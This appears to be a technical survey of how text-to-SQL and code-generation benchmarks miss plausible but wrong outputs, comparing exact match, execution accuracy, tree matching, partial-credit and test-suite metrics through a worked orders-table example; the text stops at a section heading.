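# Measuring plausible but semantically wrong outputs from code-generating models

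## Answers that run but are wrong, and how benchmarks grade them

A code-generating model is a language model that turns a request in ordinary language into a program or a database query. When the target is a database, the task is called text-to-SQL. A user types a question, the model writes a query in SQL, the standard database language, and the database returns a number or a table. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, a survey by Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), gives the simple example of a user who wants to know how many orders there were in 2023. The model has to map "how many" to `COUNT(*)` and "in 2023" to the filter `WHERE year = 2023`.

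A silent error is an output that runs and looks normal but answers the question wrongly, such as a SQL query that returns a plausible number but answers a different question. Much of the appeal of text-to-SQL is that people who cannot write SQL can use it, but they are also the least able to spot a missing filter. Developers and buyers therefore rely on benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with known answers, to learn how often a model is wrong. The measured error rate depends heavily on how the benchmark compares the model's outputs with the known answers.

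### Silent errors and visible failures

A syntax error is easy to notice because the database refuses the query and returns an error message. *TAHOE* (2026) contrasts one with a query that runs but is wrong. The syntax error is a name without quotation marks, which the Snowflake database rejects. The wrong query ends in `LIMIT 1`, so it returns a single row although the user wanted every row that tied for first place. Two other failures are as easy to notice as a syntax error: a crash, where a program stops with an exception, and a non-delivery, where an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, running code as it goes) returns no usable answer. Syntax errors, crashes and non-deliveries waste time but mislead nobody. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) calls a query that does not run "obvious and cheap", and one that runs and returns a wrong number expensive.

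An empty result is a borderline case, because the query ran but a user who asked for a list of customers and got nothing will probably suspect a mistake. In *SQLens*, Gong, Lei and colleagues (2025) built an error detector that flags a result as abnormal if it is empty or has a column containing only zeros or only NULLs (SQL's marker for a missing value). In one of their examples, the question asks how many of the clients who opened accounts at the Jesenik branch were women, and the right answer is 26. The model's query returned 0, because it searched for "jesenik" in lower case and for the gender "Female" where the database stores "F". With both filters corrected, the query would return 23, which is still wrong because the query also matches client numbers against account numbers, which do not correspond. The user might recheck a result of 0 but would not recheck 23.

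Reading the query doesn't help much either. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) points out that the SQL alone does not distinguish these failures from correct answers, because the syntax is valid, no error appears, and the query returns rows. The mistakes are ordinary. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) lists a query that groups by the wrong key, a query that lacks a required exclusion filter, and a written explanation that says trial accounts are excluded from the total when the executed query counts them.

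Longer analyses fail the same way. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*, describe an agent that had to place two top-five rankings side by side but merged them without a rule for pairing the rows. Every entry in one list was paired with every entry in the other, and the agent delivered a tidy table of 25 rows. In their audit, such normal-looking wrong results made up 405 of 580 failed runs by one agent. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, explain that these errors are hard to trace as well as hard to see, because a flawed assumption early in the work raises no exception and later steps build on it.

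As systems improve, a smaller share of their errors are visible failures. Gong and colleagues ran several text-to-SQL systems on 1,534 questions. With a plain prompt, 589 of the 684 wrong queries had no syntax error. With CHESS, the most accurate system they tried, 490 of the 497 wrong queries had none. In *Spider 2.0-AIFunc*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 465 tasks whose queries call a language model from inside SQL. Queries from the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran 99.4% of the time but matched the expected result 70.3% of the time.

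Program repair shows a similar gap. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 50 bug reports from real Python projects, with five attempts at each. GPT-5 submitted a code change on all 250 of its runs, and 44% of the changes passed the project's tests. On 19 of the 50 bugs, all five of its changes failed, and the wrong fixes resembled one another. An operator who took consistency as a sign of correctness would have been wrong on these bugs.

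The difference between "ran" and "matched" is only a rough count of silent errors. It includes empty results that a user would have noticed, and the comparison with the expected answer is sometimes wrong.

### What a benchmark item contains

A text-to-SQL item has a question, a schema (the tables, their columns, and the links between them), a populated database, and a reference query, which the benchmark's annotators wrote as the right answer. Many papers call it the gold query. Some items add a hint about what the stored values mean. In benchmarks for general programming, an item has a task description, often some existing code, and a set of tests that take the place of the reference query. Three text-to-SQL benchmarks come up often.

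**Spider** (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) contains 10,181 questions and 5,693 distinct queries over 200 databases. Eleven students spent about 1,000 hours creating it. In its main setting, models are tested on databases that do not appear in the training questions.

**BIRD**, introduced by Li, Hui and colleagues (2023) in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?*, has 12,751 question–query pairs over 95 databases containing 33.4 gigabytes of often messy data. It includes hints, such as that "center" in a basketball table means `pos = C`. Two annotators independently wrote a query for each question, and experts settled the cases where the two queries returned different results.

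***Spider 2.0*** (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains 632 tasks from business settings. Its databases often have more than 1,000 columns and run on commercial systems such as BigQuery and Snowflake. In the full version, an agent explores a project's code and documentation and may write many queries. A script then checks the final table, text or database.

Such benchmarks usually report execution accuracy, the share of questions on which the generated query and the reference query return the same result on one fixed database. Two queries can be written differently and still count as a match.

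### A running example

A small table shows what that score can miss. A shop keeps its orders in `orders(id, region, status, amount)`:

| id | region | status | amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | completed | 100 |
| 2 | North | completed | 250 |
| 3 | South | cancelled | 80 |
| 4 | South | completed | 120 |

The question is "What is the revenue from completed orders in the North?" The reference query sums `amount` over the rows that meet both conditions and returns 350. Suppose three models answer with queries A, B and C.

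```
Reference: SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders
           WHERE region = 'North' AND status = 'completed'

Query A:   SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders
           WHERE region = 'North'

Query B:   SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders
           WHERE region IN ('North') AND status IN ('completed')

Query C:   SELECT SUM(o.amount)
           FROM orders o JOIN order_items i ON i.order_id = o.id
           WHERE o.region = 'North' AND o.status = 'completed'
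```

Query A omits the status filter but still returns 350, because both northern orders happen to be completed. Query B is equivalent to the reference, since `IN` with a single value means the same as `=`. Query C joins a second table that lists the items in each order. Order 1 has two rows there and order 2 has one, so the join counts order 1's 100 twice and the total comes to 450.

Now the shop records one more order, (5, North, cancelled, 60).

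| Query | Result on four rows | Result on five rows | Always agrees with the reference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 350 | 350 | |
| A | 350 | 410 | no |
| B | 350 | 350 | yes |
| C | 450 | 450 | no |

A user who receives 450 from query C has no reason to doubt it, but a benchmark that runs the query on the four rows detects the error. Query A returns the right number today and passes the benchmark, but it will return wrong numbers once someone cancels an order in the North. If the user saved the query in a weekly report, nobody will be checking its logic by then.

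Errors like the one in Query A do occur in generated queries. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) tested 144 generated queries against explicit business definitions, and 104 failed to conform. Of these, 43 returned the right value on the current database, so a check of the current answer would have passed them. The most common defect was in how queries subtracted refunds from sales. If there are no refunds, SQL gives their total as NULL instead of zero, so the difference is also NULL, and a final clean-up step turns it into a reported revenue of 0. The error doesn't appear as long as every period has at least one refund.

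### Equivalence and the order of strictness

Semantic equivalence distinguishes B from A. Two queries are semantically equivalent if they return the same result on every possible database with the given schema, or q₁(w) = q₂(w) for all such databases w (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020, *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*). A database on which two queries return different results is called a counterexample database, and one is enough to prove that the queries are not equivalent. The five-row table is a counterexample database for query A.

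Proving that two queries are equivalent is much harder. There are infinitely many possible databases, and queries that agree on a thousand of them may still differ on another. Equivalence of arbitrary SQL queries is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly for every pair. Chu, Weitz and colleagues (2016) point out in *HoTTSQL* that it is decidable for conjunctive queries, roughly those that only join tables, filter by equality and pick out columns. Their decision procedure can prove, for instance, that a query with a redundant self-join returns the same distinct values as the query without it. The orders queries fall outside that class because they compute a sum. Individual cases can still be easy, and anyone who knows what `IN` means can see that B is equivalent to the reference. But no benchmark can compute semantic equivalence for every pair of queries, so each one uses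 a substitute.

A substitute metric makes a false acceptance when it passes a wrong output and a false rejection when it fails a right one. Most papers call these false positives and false negatives. Execution accuracy on the four rows falsely accepts query A, while comparing the query's text with the reference falsely rejects query B. In 2018, Yu and colleagues warned that matching a query against the reference clause by clause can fail a correct query with an unfamiliar structure, and that comparing results can pass a wrong one if, for example, both queries return NULL. They suggested that the two measures complement each other.

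Zhong and colleagues put the main options in order of strictness:

exact match ⇒ semantic equivalence ⇒ agreement on a test suite ⇒ agreement on one database

A test suite here is a chosen set of databases, and each arrow means that a query that passes the test on its left also passes the test on its right. A query identical to the reference is equivalent to it. An equivalent query agrees with the reference on any set of databases, and a query that agrees on the whole set agrees on each member. None of the arrows can be reversed. Query B is equivalent to the reference but not an exact match. Query A agrees on one database but fails on a suite that includes the five-row table. Query C is not equivalent, but it returns 350 on any version of these tables in which each order has exactly one item, so it would pass a suite made up only of such databases.

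On the same set of outputs, the pass rate can only stay the same or rise as grading moves from exact match to a test suite to a single database. Exact match gives a lower bound on the share of outputs equivalent to their references, a test suite gives an upper bound, and a single database gives a looser upper bound.

The last arrow holds only if the single database belongs to the suite, and the first holds only if "exact match" covers the entire text, including constants. Spider's matching metric ignores constants, so it would accept the reference query with a constant changed to the South, even though the two queries are not equivalent.

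### Wrong output, wrong reference, faulty question

All of these metrics compare the model's query with the reference query, not with what the user wanted. A mismatch may mean that the output is wrong, as in A and C, that the reference is wrong, or that the question has no single right answer.

If the annotator had forgotten the status filter, query A would be the reference and the expected answer on the five rows would be 410. Query B, which is correct, would fail, and a model that made the same mistake as the annotator would pass. Stricter comparison would not help, because even a perfect equivalence test would reject B.

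*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) documents real references of this kind. One question asks for the mobile number of a student named Timmothy Ward. The reference query searches for the name in lower case, but the database stores it with capitals, so the reference returns an empty table while the model's query returns the number. Another question asks which car model saves the most gasoline. The database stores miles per gallon as text, so the reference sorts the figures alphabetically and returns citroen, while the model's query converts them to numbers and returns mazda. A third reference joins professionals to the treatments they carried out without specifying how the rows match, so it returns fifteen names instead of five. In each case an AI audit judged the model's answer more faithful to the question, which seems right.

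Careful annotation reduces such mistakes but doesn't eliminate them. BIRD's experts reworked any question whose reference returned NULL until the reference returned a result, which was meant to fix cases like Timmothy Ward's. This check would not catch the citroen case, a silent error in the reference itself. Li and colleagues argue that two skilled annotators working independently are unlikely to produce the same wrong result on a large database. That seems right for accidental slips but is less convincing for misreadings, because two people can easily misread an unclear question in the same way.

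Some questions have more than one defensible answer. Gong and colleagues give the example of "total sales last quarter" in a database with separate columns for gross and net sales. Spider's creators deliberately excluded such questions. For example, they asked for the university class with the most students rather than the most popular one, since "popular" could refer to ratings or enrolment. A Spider score therefore measures performance only on questions that somebody has already made clear, though Spider's creators acknowledged that people also ask real systems ambiguous ones.

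Spider 2.0's questions often don't specify which columns to return, so its evaluation scripts check only the essential ones. Liu and colleagues report that the maintainers first released each task with one reference query, then found that many tasks have several valid queries that return different correct results, and have been updating the evaluation since.

Some questions have no correct query. If the shop's manager wants revenue net of refunds, which can't be computed from the orders table, the best response is to say so. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* observes that a benchmark built on reference queries must either omit such a question or score it against an arbitrary choice. A model that always produces a confident number loses nothing if the question is omitted and may gain credit if it is scored.

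Dave and colleagues give 81.67% as the strongest published test result on BIRD, and Li and colleagues measured 92.96% for humans. Both figures are rates of agreement with reference queries, on one database per question. Accidental agreements like query A's make such a score higher than the true rate of correct answers, and wrong references and unclear questions mostly make it lower, so the score alone does not show whether it is too high or too low.

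## Comparing a query's text, or its result on one database, with the reference

The easiest way to grade a generated query is to compare its text with the reference query's, which requires no database. The next easiest is to run both queries on the benchmark's own database and compare the results. Most published text-to-SQL scores come from one of these two methods, and in both, choices about how to make the comparison can change whether a query is marked correct.

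### Exact string match and exact set match

Exact string match compares the two queries as plain text. *Query Carefully* (2025) describes a typical version, which converts both queries to lower case, removes extra spaces and checks whether the strings are identical. Queries A, B and C from the shop example all differ from the reference, so all three fail. A and C should fail, but B should pass because it is equivalent to the reference. Dave and colleagues point out that a query can fail just because the two conditions around an `AND` are swapped.

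This version can also pass a wrong query. It lower-cases constants as well as keywords, so a query that searches for "jesenik" would match a reference that searches for "Jesenik", even though only the reference finds any rows.

Yu and colleagues designed exact set match for Spider so that order would stop mattering. A script parses both queries, splits each into clauses (SELECT, WHERE, GROUP BY, ORDER BY and the keywords used), and turns each clause into a set of parts. It then compares the sets clause by clause, and the query passes only if every pair agrees. For instance, `SELECT avg(col1), max(col2), min(col1)` becomes the set {(avg, min, col1), (max, col2)}, and so does the same clause with its terms in any other order. The shop's queries come apart like this, with the constants left out because Spider's metric ignores them:

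| Query | SELECT | Tables | WHERE | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | SUM(amount) | orders | region =, status = | |
| A | SUM(amount) | orders | region = | fails, correctly |
| B | SUM(amount) | orders | region IN, status IN | fails, wrongly |
| C | SUM(amount) | orders, order_items | region =, status = | fails, correctly |

So exact set match gives the same three verdicts as string match. Spider's script cannot parse a list of values after `IN`, so it would fail on query B before comparing it with the reference. Query C fails only because it names an extra table, and the same rule rejects harmless joins. Zhong and colleagues show a query that correctly counts cars above 150 horsepower but fails because it needlessly joins the table of car names.

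### Wrong queries that Spider's script accepted

Although the metric is strict, its official script accepted some wrong queries, partly by design. In 2018 the best model Yu and colleagues tried matched only 12.4% of references on unseen databases, and they considered it more useful to test whether models got the structure right. They assumed that users would supply the constants, so a query for the wrong region passes.

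Zhong and colleagues found that a bug made the script ignore join conditions. Suppose a question about the shop needs both tables, and the reference joins them with `ON i.order_id = o.id`. A query that joins them with `ON i.id = o.id` still passes, even though it meaninglessly matches item numbers against order numbers. The bug distorted the ranking of systems. Across 21 systems submitted to Spider, the rank correlation between the official scores and scores from running the queries on many databases rose from 40% to 91% once the bug was fixed.

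Ascoli, Kandikonda and Choi (2024), in *ETM*, found more gaps by collecting queries that exact set match accepted but execution rejected, which should not happen if exact set match is the stricter test. The script checks for `DISTINCT` only inside functions such as `COUNT`, so it treats `SELECT DISTINCT name` and `SELECT name` as the same. It accepts `LIMIT 2` for `LIMIT 1`, even with the optional check on constants switched on. It also ignores parentheses, although `x AND (y OR z)` and `x AND y OR z` select different rows. Ascoli and colleagues add that papers still report Spider results with the checks on constants and `DISTINCT` switched off, even though the original reason for not checking constants no longer applies, because current models fill them in themselves.

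### Matching trees instead of clauses

Ascoli and colleagues' own metric, Enhanced Tree Matching (ETM), parses each query into a syntax tree, which records how its parts nest. It then rewrites both trees into a standard form and checks whether they are identical. Nine preprocessing rules remove differences such as capitalization, table aliases and column order. Another 26 rules cover pairs of equivalent expressions, and 16 of those apply only if the schema guarantees some condition. For example, `COUNT(dog_id)` equals `COUNT(*)` only if the schema forbids missing values (NULLs) in `dog_id`, since `COUNT` on a column skips them.

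ETM judges all three shop queries correctly. B passes because one rule equates `IN` with a series of `=` tests, and A fails because no rule removes a filter on status. ETM also has a rule for dropping an unnecessary join, but it applies only when the selected columns come from the table that holds the foreign key. Here that table is `order_items`, and the join cannot multiply its rows because each item belongs to exactly one order. C selects `amount` from `orders`, whose rows the join can multiply, so the rule does not apply and C fails.

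Ascoli and colleagues then measured errors for seven systems on Spider's evaluation set and five on BIRD's development set, with the checks on constants and `DISTINCT` switched on. The ranges below run from the best to the worst system, as percentages of all outputs:

| Metric | Spider: false acceptances | Spider: false rejections | BIRD: false acceptances | BIRD: false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
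| Exact set match | 2.8–6.1 | 3.2–17.5 | 1.1–1.7 | 20.7–28.9 |
| Execution | 10.0–23.0 | 0 | 11.1–17.9 | 0 |
| ETM | 0–0.1 | 0 | 0–0.3 | 0.8–2.7 |

DAIL-SQL, a system that prompts GPT-4 with similar worked examples, passed the execution check on 50.1% of BIRD's questions. By this standard, 17.4 of those percentage points, about a third of its passes, were false acceptances.

Ascoli and colleagues apply a strict standard, though, counting a query as wrong if it matches the reference only under an assumption that the schema does not enforce. If the schema permits an order without a region, then `COUNT(region)` in place of `COUNT(*)` is a false acceptance, even if the shop never records such an order. The query is fragile, but it may never mislead anyone. The strict standard probably explains part of why these rates are higher than those Zhong and colleagues measured with generated databases.

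ETM's own error rates also call for some caution. Ascoli and colleagues wrote its rules after examining the correct queries that exact set match had rejected, so we would expect few false rejections on outputs from the same systems. ETM might wrongly reject more queries from a newer model that writes SQL differently. At least two of the rules, as printed, are also unsound. One treats any query as equal to the `UNION` of that query with itself, but `UNION` removes duplicates. For example, `SELECT region FROM orders` returns four rows from the shop's table, while its union with itself returns two. Another equates a `LEFT JOIN` that keeps only unmatched rows with `NOT IN`, which returns no rows if the second table's column contains a NULL. These errors look easy to fix and may rarely matter in practice, but they show how hard it is to write equivalence rules for SQL by hand.

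Text matching also penalises an unfamiliar style. On Spider's development set, C3, which prompts ChatGPT without examples, scored below the fine-tuned CodeS by 3.7 points on execution, 16.8 on ETM and 32.5 on exact set match. Fine-tuned models learn to write like Spider's annotators, which raises their exact set match scores. On BIRD, the script's parser failed so often that no system scored above 9.1%. For these reasons, most benchmarks now run the queries instead.

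### Execution accuracy and its comparison rules

Write R(q, D) for the result of running query q on database D. For N questions with generated queries q̂ᵢ, reference queries qᵢ and databases Dᵢ, execution accuracy is

EX = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[ R(q̂ᵢ, Dᵢ) ≈ R(qᵢ, Dᵢ) ]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Everything depends on the sign ≈. Two results can contain the same information and differ in form, and each benchmark has its own rule for which differences to forgive.

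**Duplicates.** SQL results are bags, in which the same row can occur several times. Converting a result to a set discards the repeats. According to *ModularSQL* (2026), both of BIRD's official evaluation scripts convert results to sets before comparing them, and papers that report BIRD scores, such as *ReToolSQL* (2026), do the same. Suppose the shop's manager asks for the amount of each completed northern order instead of the total. The reference returns 100 and 250. A query with C's faulty join returns 100, 100 and 250, which is the same set, so BIRD's rule accepts it. A manager who adds up the column in a spreadsheet gets 450 instead of 350. In query C itself, the doubling happens inside `SUM` and changes the total, so any comparison rule catches it. *UniQL* (2026) uses a stricter rule that preserves duplicate counts, which seems the better default.

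**Row order.** SQL doesn't guarantee row order unless the query contains `ORDER BY`, so a script that compares rows in sequence can reject a correct query. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) gives the example of a plain product list returned in a different order. But ignoring order everywhere lets some wrong queries pass. If the user asks for orders sorted from largest to smallest, BIRD's set comparison also accepts smallest to largest. UniQL checks the order only where the query specifies one.

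Published descriptions of BIRD's rule do not all agree. *Agentar-Scale-SQL* (2025), which presents the system behind the 81.67% test score quoted earlier, describes a metric that gives 0 for any difference in row order, whereas a comparison of sets ignores row order.

**Column order.** *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (2025) lists column order among the things that BIRD ignores, while *SIRIUS-SQL* (2026) says that BIRD requires it to match and Spider does not. SIRIUS-SQL must be right about BIRD, because the script compares sets of tuples, and tuples are ordered, so (North, 350) does not match (350, North). Requiring the same column order rejects some good answers, but ignoring it can let wrong ones through when two columns hold the same kind of value. For example, if the user asks for completed and then cancelled revenue in the South,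 the answer is 120 and 80, but a rule that ignores column order also accepts 80 and 120.

**Extra columns.** A strict rule rejects an answer that includes an order's id next to its amount when the reference has only the amount. *Query Carefully* labels results "soft correct" if they differ only in row order, column names or an added identifier. More permissive rules search the generated result for columns that match the reference. *Closing the Cross-Dialect Gap* (2026) pairs columns that contain the same distinct values and then compares the rows, which is necessary because two columns can contain the same values in different combinations.

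**NULL and empty results.** If the shop has no orders in the West, `SELECT SUM(amount)` returns one row containing NULL, `SELECT amount` returns no rows, and a sum wrapped in `COALESCE(…, 0)` returns 0. A script that compares results literally treats these as three different answers, though a user may read them all as "nothing sold". The script can also miss an error. Query A lacks a filter, but both it and the reference return NULL for the West, so their results match. Any two queries that return empty lists also match, even if one of them is wrong.

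**Rounding.** The average completed order is 156.666…, so a query that rounds to two decimal places returns 156.67 and fails an exact comparison. Allowing a tolerance fixes this but also accepts some wrong results. In SQLite, `SUM(amount) / COUNT(*)` on integers drops the fraction and returns 156, which is within half a percent of the right answer. A tolerance of 1% would accept it, along with any query that leaves a few small orders out of a large total.

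An execution accuracy of 70% under one set of scoring rules is not comparable with 70% under another, because the same outputs could score higher or lower under different rules.

### Wrong queries that return the right result

No comparison rule can detect that a query like A matches the reference only by coincidence. The queries in each pair below agree on the shop's original four orders. As before, order 1 has two items and order 2 has one.

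```
Redundant-looking filter (how many cancelled orders in the South?)
  right: SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE region = 'South' AND status = 'cancelled'
  wrong: SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE status = 'cancelled'

Missing DISTINCT (how many regions have an order above 100?)
  right: SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT region) FROM orders WHERE amount > 100
  wrong: SELECT COUNT(region) FROM orders WHERE amount > 100

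Boundary value (how many orders are above 200?)
  right: SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE amount > 200
  wrong: SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE amount >= 200

Tie under LIMIT 1 (which orders have the highest amount?)
  right: SELECT id FROM orders WHERE amount = (SELECT MAX(amount) FROM orders)
  wrong: SELECT id FROM orders ORDER BY amount DESC LIMIT 1

Join that happens not to multiply rows (what is order 2 worth?)
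  right: SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders WHERE id = 2
  wrong: SELECT SUM(o.amount) FROM orders o JOIN order_items i ON i.order_id = o.id WHERE o.id = 2

Maximum used as a count (how many orders are there?)
  right: SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders
  wrong: SELECT MAX(id) FROM orders
```

| Coincidence | Both queries return | They differ once the shop has |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant-looking filter | 1 | a cancelled order in the North |
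| Missing DISTINCT | 2 | another southern order above 100 |
| Boundary value | 1 | an order of exactly 200 |
| Tie under LIMIT 1 | order 2 | another order of 250 |
| Join that does not multiply rows | 250 | a second item in order 2 |
| Maximum used as a count | 4 | a gap in the order numbers |

The changes in the last column are all ordinary, and any working shop would meet most of them within weeks. But benchmark databases do not change, and Ascoli and colleagues observe that many tables in BIRD, and especially in Spider, lack the edge cases that would expose such assumptions. Wrong queries are probably most likely to go undetected when the answer is a small number, since many different queries return 1 or 2.

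The schema can determine whether two queries are equivalent or agree only by coincidence. If the schema declared `amount` unique, no tie could occur, and the two queries for the highest amount would always agree on this kind of table. ETM checks for this declaration before it treats them as equal. Execution accuracy compares only their results on the rows in the database.

Ties can also make execution reject a correct query. If the reference ends in `LIMIT 1` and two orders share the top amount, the database may return one for the reference and the other for the generated query. Closing the Cross-Dialect Gap handles this with an additional query that lists every row the reference could legitimately have returned at the cut-off. The method must still determine whether a question asks for an ordered answer. If it misclassifies an ordered question as unordered, it can accept rows in the wrong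 order, which the paper identifies as its main remaining source of false acceptances.

### Partial credit

Execution accuracy gives 0 to a result with one extra row and also to a result whose rows are all unrelated to the reference. Several metrics therefore give partial credit. *BAPPA* (2025) reports one of these, Soft-F1, on BIRD's 500-question Mini-Dev set. Soft-F1 compares corresponding rows and counts the elements that appear in both results, only in the generated result, or only in the reference result.

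Malekpour, Riahi and colleagues (2026), in *SQLMorph*, work with cells. Their procedure first pairs up the columns, either by name or by the similarity of their names and contents. It then counts the rows that occur in both results, respecting duplicates, and multiplies by the number of paired columns to get the matched cells. (A looser setting also gives credit for rows that agree in some cells, and another skips the pairing of columns.) From there:

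- precision = matched cells / cells in the generated result
- recall = matched cells / cells in the reference result
- F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the manager asks for the id and amount of each completed order in the North, and the model forgets the status filter, as in query A. On the five-row table, the reference returns (1, 100) and (2, 250), which is four cells. The generated query also returns the cancelled order (5, 60), for a total of six cells. Four cells match, so precision is 4/6 = 0.67, recall is 4/4 = 1 and F1 is 0.80. A developer can see from the high recall and lower precision that the query selects too much, which helps in finding the error.

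On the original four rows, though, the same faulty query returns exactly the reference's result, so precision, recall and F1 are all 1. SQLMorph assigns full marks whenever the two results are identical, so its partial credit can only describe errors that execution has already caught. On BIRD, SQLMorph would also detect the duplicate in 100, 100, 250, but only because it compares bags instead of sets. Execution accuracy could do the same without partial credit.

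The experiments in SQLMorph fit this reading. Malekpour and colleagues took reference queries from BIRD, made one change to each, such as deleting a condition or raising a limit, and scored the results. Raising the limit cut precision by 76 points and did not change recall, while lowering it cut recall by about 60 points and precision by at most 4. Precision and recall therefore separate the two kinds of mistake, but execution accuracy was 0 for every type of change, including changes from `<` to `<=`, which often make no difference to the result on real data. The reported figures therefore seem to cover only changes that execution had already detected.

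For totals and counts, partial credit is almost all-or-nothing. Query C returns 450 and the reference returns 350. These single cells do not match, so precision and recall are both 0, as they would be if the query had returned 7. This may be why deleting one filter condition lowered recall by 60 points in the experiment. Extra rows alone should not lower recall, but they change the result when a query returns a sum.

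An error can also score high and still be harmful. In one of SQLMorph's examples, the user wants the names and addresses of schools whose two enrolment figures differ by more than 30. MAC-SQL, one of the tested systems, returns the right schools but adds their city and postcode. Two of its four columns match, so precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. The order list that included a cancelled order scored higher, at 0.80. Yet any user can ignore the extra columns, while few would notice the cancelled order. Results that are nearly right look more plausible than results that are far off, so the silent errors with the highest partial credit may well be the hardest to spot.

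Some graded metrics even miss errors that execution accuracy catches. *LLM-Driven Data Generation and a Novel Soft Metric for Evaluating Text-to-SQL* (2025) proposes a score based on which values each column contains and how often, regardless of order. If a query swapped the revenues of the North and the South, each column would still contain the right values, so a score of this kind would miss the error.

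Eizaguirre, Tissen and Sánchez-Artigas (2026), in *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at Text-to-"Big SQL"?*, consider cost when giving partial credit, because rerunning a query over a very large database is expensive. They distinguish three outcomes. A result with the wrong number of rows is invalid, and they call it a silent failure because the user may not notice. A result with missing columns is also invalid. A result with extra columns is valid, since the user can drop them, but it loses marks. On the five-row table, queries A and C both correctly return one row and one column, but the value is wrong. None of the three classes describes this error, although the scoring formula would still reject both results because it requires the generated result to contain the reference's result.

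The score for a valid result is the share of returned columns that the user needed, multiplied by the ratio of the reference query's running time to the agent's total time. The user needed two of the four columns in MAC-SQL's school list, so if the reference took one second and the agent ten, the score would be 2/4 × 1/10 = 0.05.

Accepting extra columns greatly reduces the error count. Eizaguirre and colleagues ran 11 models on 10 BIRD questions, 50 times each, and 930 of the 5,500 outputs differed from the expected result. They identified 1,730 errors in those outputs by hand, of which 627 were extra columns. They consider outputs with extra columns valid, which is reasonable for many of them.

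One of their own examples has a more serious fault. The question asks which year had the most races, and the reference query counts the races in each year. Claude Opus 4.5 instead took the highest round number in each year and returned it next to the year. Eizaguirre and colleagues treat the extra column as the main fault, but the query also uses a maximum as a count, so it finds the right year only if gaps in the round numbers don't change which year ranks first. BIRD's hint for this question specified the maximum, so the error is hardly the model's own. Strict execution accuracy rejected the query because of the extra column, and the more forgiving rule accepts it even though it doesn't count races.

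Eizaguirre and colleagues also estimate the expected cost of a valid answer as C/p, where C is the cost of one attempt and p is the fraction of attempts that are valid. GPT-5.2 answered one BIRD question correctly in only 4% of attempts, so a valid answer cost about 20 cents, compared with 0.6 cents for Gemini 3 Flash, which always got it right. The formula assumes that someone recognises each invalid result and tries again. If nobody notices the error, the user pays for one attempt and keeps the wrong result.

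## Running both queries on many generated databases

A test suite that includes the shop's five-row table shows that query A is wrong, but someone has to know to add the fifth row. The hard part of building a suite is choosing the databases before knowing what mistakes a model will make. Zhong and colleagues developed a method for doing this in 2020. That November, Yu and colleagues announced on the Spider benchmark's code page that the resulting score, test-suite accuracy, had become its official metric.

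If Sᵢ is the set of databases for question i, and the other symbols are those used for execution accuracy, then

TS = (1/N) · Σᵢ Π_{D ∈ Sᵢ} 1[ R(q̂ᵢ, D) ≈ R(qᵢ, D) ]

The product equals 1 only if the results match on every database in the set, so a single mismatch fails the query.

### How the algorithm picks its databases

Purely random rows would be useless for most questions. If the region column held only random strings, no order would be in the North, so the reference and query A would both return NULL. Running every query on thousands of databases would also be slow. Zhong and colleagues therefore generate many databases and keep the few that expose likely mistakes. A database separates two queries, or is a counterexample for them, if their results on it differ.

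1. **Write neighbour queries.** A neighbour is the reference with one change. The program may replace a whole number with a random one or with the next number up or down. It may replace a string with a random string, with part of the original, or with the original plus extra characters. It may also swap a comparison operator or a column, or delete a piece such as a filter condition. It discards neighbours that don't run. It makes only one change at a time because two can cancel out: for whole numbers, `> 34` and `>= 35` mean the same.
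2. **Sample random databases.** If one table has a foreign key pointing to another, the program fills the other table first and then draws the key's values from it. The remaining columns get random values of the right type, with numbers from −2⁶³ to 2⁶³. The program also mixes in the reference's own constants and close variants of them, so that some rows meet its conditions and others narrowly miss.
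3. **Keep the useful ones.** Starting from an empty suite, the program takes the random databases one by one. It keeps a database only if it separates the reference from some neighbour that no database in the suite has separated yet.

The aim is to find the smallest suite that separates every neighbour from the reference. This greedy procedure finds a small suite, but doesn't guarantee the smallest.

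The neighbours stand in for the errors that real models make. A suite needs a northern order that isn't completed to distinguish the reference from a neighbour without the status filter, and that order will also expose many other mistakes about status. Software testers call it coverage when the test data exercise every part of the reference.

### A suite for the shop

The reference query sums `amount` over completed orders in the North. Five of its neighbours illustrate the procedure: one without the status filter (query A), one without the region filter, one that sums `id`, one that filters for the region "Nort", and one that tests `status <> 'completed'`. On the shop's original four rows, all of them except query A return a different result from the reference.

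Suppose the program samples three databases. They are much smaller than real ones, and their numbers are easier to read.

| Database | Orders (id, region, status, amount) | Reference | No status filter | No region filter | `SUM(id)` | "Nort" | `<>` | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (7, North, completed, 40), (3, qzt, completed, 15) | 40 | 40 | 55 | 7 | NULL | NULL | keep |
| 2 | (5, North, completed, 60), (12, Northx, completed, 9) | 60 | 60 | 69 | 5 | NULL | NULL | discard |
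| 3 | (8, North, completed, 25), (2, North, hkw, 70) | 25 | 95 | 25 | 8 | NULL | 70 | keep |

Database 1 separates four neighbours, and database 2 separates the same four. Database 3 separates the last one because it has a northern order with a status other than "completed". The suite therefore consists of databases 1 and 3.

Query A fails on database 3, where it returns 95 instead of 25. Query B returns the same result as the reference on both databases and passes, as it should. Query C also joins the table of order items. The reference doesn't use that table, but the program still has to fill it. If the program draws the order numbers 8, 8 and 2 for three items, query C counts order 8 twice and returns 50 on database 3.

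### Results for 21 Spider systems

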